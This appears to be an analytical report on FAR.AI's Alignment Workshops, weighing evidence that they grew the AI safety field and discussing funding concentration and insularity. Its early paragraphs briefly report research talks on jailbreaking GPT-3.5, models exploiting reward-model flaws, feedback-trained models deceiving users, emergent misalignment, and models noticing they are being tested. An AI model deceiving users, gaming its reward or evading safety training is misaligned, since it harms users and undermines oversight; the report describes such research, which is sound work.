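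In New Orleans that December, Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. According to Tan's report for FAR.AI, Bengio proposed Bayesian methods, which track the probability of each of many explanations. He also called for a network of AI labs under democratic control. Zico Kolter demonstrated "jailbreaking" live by tricking GPT-3.5 into ignoring its safety training and explaining how to hotwire a car.

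Jan Leike's Vienna keynote in July 2024 was about supervising AI on tasks where nobody has a reliable answer to check against. He recommended adversarial evaluations to find subtle flaws that an ordinary check would miss. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, told the same audience that a decade and thousands of papers on defending against such attacks had achieved little. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* quotes him asking alignment researchers to "learn from our mistakes".

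Anca Dragan opened the Santa Cruz workshop with a talk called "Optimized Misalignment". Developers often train a model against a reward model, a second system that scores its answers, and Dragan warned that a powerful AI could end up pursuing the flaws in those scores. Micah Carroll gave an example later in the programme. According to Tan's summary, language models trained on user feedback learned to deceive some users, depending on traits the models had detected.

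Owain Evans told the Singapore workshop about "emergent misalignment". Training a language model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* mentions models promoting self-harm and expressing Nazi sympathies in response to harmless questions.

Several San Diego talks returned to subjects from earlier workshops. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness of being tested, a problem Cotra had raised, had gone from 1–2% in one Anthropic model to 20.6% in experimental ones. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that testers could still jailbreak every leading model, although for some the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. Neel Nanda had argued in Vienna that researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a model. In San Diego, according to *San Diego Alignment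 Workshop 2025*, Nanda explained why a team at Google DeepMind had given up on understanding models completely and turned to narrower work that it could check on current models.

The recordings are a good record of how the field's thinking changed over almost three years, but much weaker evidence that the workshops caused the change. Most speakers presented research done elsewhere, often for papers or company reports that would have come out anyway. FAR.AI added an audience, and the value of that depends on what the people in it did afterward.

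### How a workshop could build a field

FAR.AI argued in its 2023 roundup, *What's New at FAR.AI*, that AI safety needs both more contributors and more productive ones. A workshop adds contributors only if FAR.AI invites someone whose work could change. That person then has to learn about a problem worth working on, meet people who can help, and do something different.

FAR.AI's application form probably gives it much of the information needed to work out what share of attendees were new to the subject, but it has not published any of it. The workshops may also benefit specialists, by keeping experienced researchers in the field or stopping two teams from duplicating each other's work.

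FAR.AI could find out what attendees learned by asking them, before and after a workshop, which problems they thought important and why. No such survey is public for any of the six workshops. Smaller groups have done something similar. *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports that 400 people registered for the online event, 60 to 100 took part in sessions and 19 answered a survey afterward. Nineteen answers are too few to prove much, but the organisers disclosed how far participation fell short of registration.

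The most detailed public evidence on learning and meeting people at the workshops is *My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account by the ERA:AI fellow who attended the London workshop in March 2026, after the period this report covers. The writer came from physics and industry machine learning and was studying "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The writer asked many attendees whether to look for leftover knowledge in a model's weights or in its activity as it runs. Several asked in return what exactly the project was trying to find out, which the writer found more useful than a direct answer.

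Two people recommended the same researcher in separate meetings, and that researcher then criticised the project as a peer reviewer would. Another researcher shared a draft over coffee and suggested a possible collaboration after the fellowship.

This is what FAR.AI hopes will happen, and the details make the account more convincing than general praise. But the writer had already entered the field through a competitive fellowship, and the workshop improved an existing project. The collaboration was still a possibility when the account appeared. It is also one account, by someone who chose to write about a good experience.

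Papers by people who met at a workshop, or papers that thank a workshop in their acknowledgements, would be better evidence of collaboration. FAR.AI names no such paper in its reports on the workshops. Tan mentions "collaborations fostered at this event" in a report on New Orleans but doesn't identify any. The clearest written result is a position paper that came out of a different FAR.AI meeting, the April 2024 workshop on quantitative safety guarantees.

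FAR.AI writes in *Past Events* that the scientists "had independently converged" on the approach before it brought them together for that meeting. This is a reason not to credit New Orleans with the result, even though Bengio had given a keynote there on much the same subject four months earlier. The meeting was also small and specialised, and a group that already agrees on an approach can write a paper much more easily than 150 people with different interests.

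There is no public evidence that any of the six workshops led people to change what they work on. It is not too early to look, since someone who changed direction after the New Orleans workshop has had three years to produce useful work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, apparently replying to comments on their own 2026 post, wrote that in many cases people go from first engagement to useful work in under a year.

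FAR.AI could investigate whether the workshops moved people into safety research by comparing attendees' publications before and after each one, which would take little more than their names and Google Scholar profiles. It could also compare people it narrowly accepted with people it narrowly turned away. If both groups moved into safety research at the same rate, the workshop probably made little difference to those who attended. The comparison would be rough, since FAR.AI presumably picks the more promising applicants, but it would be far better than the evidence available now.

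### FAR.AI's claims and the praise it quotes

FAR.AI's own reports suggest that ChatGPT, more than the New Orleans workshop, brought AI alignment into the mainstream. The Singapore report attributes Bengio's change of mind about AI risk to the release of ChatGPT and the advances that followed. Helen Toner, speaking in Vienna, also dated the surge of attention to AI governance from ChatGPT. The New Orleans workshop took place a year after that release, when interest was already rising fast. Tan calls the workshop "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", which is hard to believe of a two-day meeting for 149 people.

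In later reports, FAR.AI makes vaguer claims. Its reports on Vienna, Santa Cruz and Singapore all end by crediting the workshop with "a stronger community committed to aligning AI with human values", in almost the same sentence, without explaining how FAR.AI could tell. The 2023 roundup states that the New Orleans workshop helped attendees explore new research directions and find collaborators, although FAR.AI dated the roundup before the workshop began. FAR.AI may have edited the text afterward, but it was probably describing at least some benefits that it only hoped for.

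On its *Events* page, FAR.AI says that its events create "lasting connections", spread early results, inform policy and guide research priorities. It attributes the effects on policy and research priorities to its specialised workshops, international dialogues and seminars, so it does not clearly claim that the Alignment Workshops had these effects.

The same page quotes three researchers. Dragan describes the Alignment Workshop as "becoming my go-to event in alignment". Brad Knox of the University of Texas calls it "the most productive academic event per unit of time that I've been to". Bengio praises FAR.AI's conferences and community support in general for coordinating global action on safety research.

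All three have had roles in the workshops, Dragan and Knox as committee members and Bengio as a keynote speaker. That doesn't make them insincere, and busy people of their standing have plenty of other events to attend. Knox's comment is the most informative because it compares the workshop with alternatives. It suggests that established researchers find the meetings a good use of their time, which is an achievement and may be why they keep coming.

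But testimonials can't show what would have happened without the workshops. Dragan was already directing a safety team at Google DeepMind. None of the three mentions a project that began at a workshop or a decision that changed because of one. Even if they had, people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and two researchers who met in New Orleans might have met at NeurIPS the following day. FAR.AI also chose which comments to display, so attendees who found a workshop useless are unlikely to appear on its website.

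The workshops have received a little outside recognition. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, recommends only two sets of meetings: the Alignment Workshops and ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment. The series seems to have become a standard place to send interested people, although attendance is by invitation.

### What the funder's surveys show

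Coefficient Giving has studied what brings people into AI safety work, and its staff think events help. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the 2026 post mentioned above, lists FAR.AI's alignment workshops among the events that tend to influence careers. It argues for capacity-building, the funder's term for field-building, on the grounds that a person who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on a problem roughly doubles what they could contribute alone.

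*Introduction & Takeaways*, a post by Rose that draws on two surveys, reports answers to the 2020 survey from 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to protect the long-term future. When asked about the few largest influences on them, respondents gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, about 30% to interactions with particular people, and about 15% to writing and other content. The large share for personal contact fits the idea that conversations at a workshop can matter. However, Rose estimates that most of the effects happened between 2015 and 2018, years before the first Alignment Workshop, and describes the survey as "primarily data about success stories".

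The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, 60% of whom named something the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first at 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 20%. Conferences run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, got 12%. FAR.AI's events are not in the published list, but their absence is almost no evidence of how influential they were, because the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The grantmaker also acknowledges that some respondents came through the organisations under study, and that people answering a funder's questions may think first of projects it funds.

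The post also includes accounts from people now working on AI safety, several of whom credit a small workshop with influencing their careers. Ryan Kidd says that Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, "brought me over from Australia" and led to meetings with leading researchers and funders. Kidd now directs MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers.

The comparison with FAR.AI's workshops is loose, though. The Icecone attendees in the post were early in their careers, and the grantmaker thinks events work partly by letting newcomers talk to professionals. Many Alignment Workshop attendees are already professionals. Two San Diego speakers, Nanda and Hobbhahn, tell their stories in the same post, but both had entered the field before FAR.AI hosted its first workshop, so people like them shouldn't be counted as results of the series.

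The surveys therefore support field-building in general better than they support this series. If Coefficient Giving has repeated the survey since 2023, the results are not public, but they would be the best available test of whether the workshops changed anyone's career.

### Does the guest list favour insiders?

An invitation-only meeting can easily end up gathering people who already agree or already know each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a field whose funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings, and warns that such a group can mistake its shared opinions for truth. The article does not discuss FAR.AI's workshops, although it quotes Adam Gleave on other matters. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is part of the circle the article criticizes.

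One criticism in the article is that safety researchers avoid mainstream academic venues. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The Alignment Workshops seem to counter this, since FAR.AI holds most of them alongside the main machine learning conferences and gives many of the speaking slots to academics.

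The workshops have also included critics, such as Krueger, who sat on the Vienna panel. Dan Hendrycks, whom Transformer quotes calling the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided", spoke in San Francisco and helped organise the New Orleans workshop. But both take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The published programmes include far fewer people who doubt that the risk is real, and the machine learning researchers attending might learn a lot from hearing a good argument for that view.

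The usual defence of selection is that people speak more frankly in a small group they trust. The London attendee thought selection made strangers willing to talk to a newcomer, because everyone had "passed a certain bar". Off-the-record rules presumably also help company employees speak more freely. The need for frankness is a good reason to limit numbers and check who is coming, but a weaker reason to favour people with strong academic records or the right contacts. FAR.AI hasn't published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much those count.

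Recordings widen access only to the talks. The London attendee said that "the conversations were where the real value was", and a student watching on YouTube misses those. If the attendee is right, the workshops mainly benefit the people FAR.AI invites, and the recordings do little to make up for a narrow guest list.

### Does one funder set the agenda?

A more serious worry is that when one organisation pays for most of a field, its views may determine which questions its researchers study. The main academic study of how this could happen is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, community-building and research reinforce each other. Forums and career advice draw people in, newcomers research the questions the community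 cares about, and that research attracts more people and money.

They examined online forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They criticized the field as a whole and did not examine FAR.AI's workshops, but a funded series of meetings between established researchers and newcomers would fit their description well.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn of "monoculture", in which a close-knit group relies on trust and reputation and stops checking its own claims. It proposes requiring researchers to publish enough for outsiders to challenge them. Recorded talks partly meet that requirement. Privacy makes conversations franker, but it also prevents outsiders from challenging what is said in them and hides any influence funders have there.

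There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy chose the workshops' speakers or topics, and the programmes extended well beyond catastrophic risk. Mark Brakel gave a lightning talk in Singapore on how big AI companies resist regulation. In San Diego, Divya Siddarth spoke about democratic control of AI and Niloofar Mireshghallah about privacy.

But a funder can shape a meeting without choosing the participants. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the grantmaker names MATS, the Berkeley research centre Constellation and FAR.AI's events among its biggest grantees. A young researcher could train at one of these, work at another and find collaborators at the third. If FAR.AI then invited that researcher to speak purely on merit, the programme would still reflect the funder's earlier choices about whom to support. Removing this influence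 would require other large funders across the field, which FAR.AI can't bring about by itself.

FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that having several funders helps it "maintain research independence". That would be a reasonable answer if the other funders' shares were large, but Coefficient Giving appears to have provided most of the money. New Orleans is the only workshop with two probable backers, so on the public record the series' funding has become less diverse since then.
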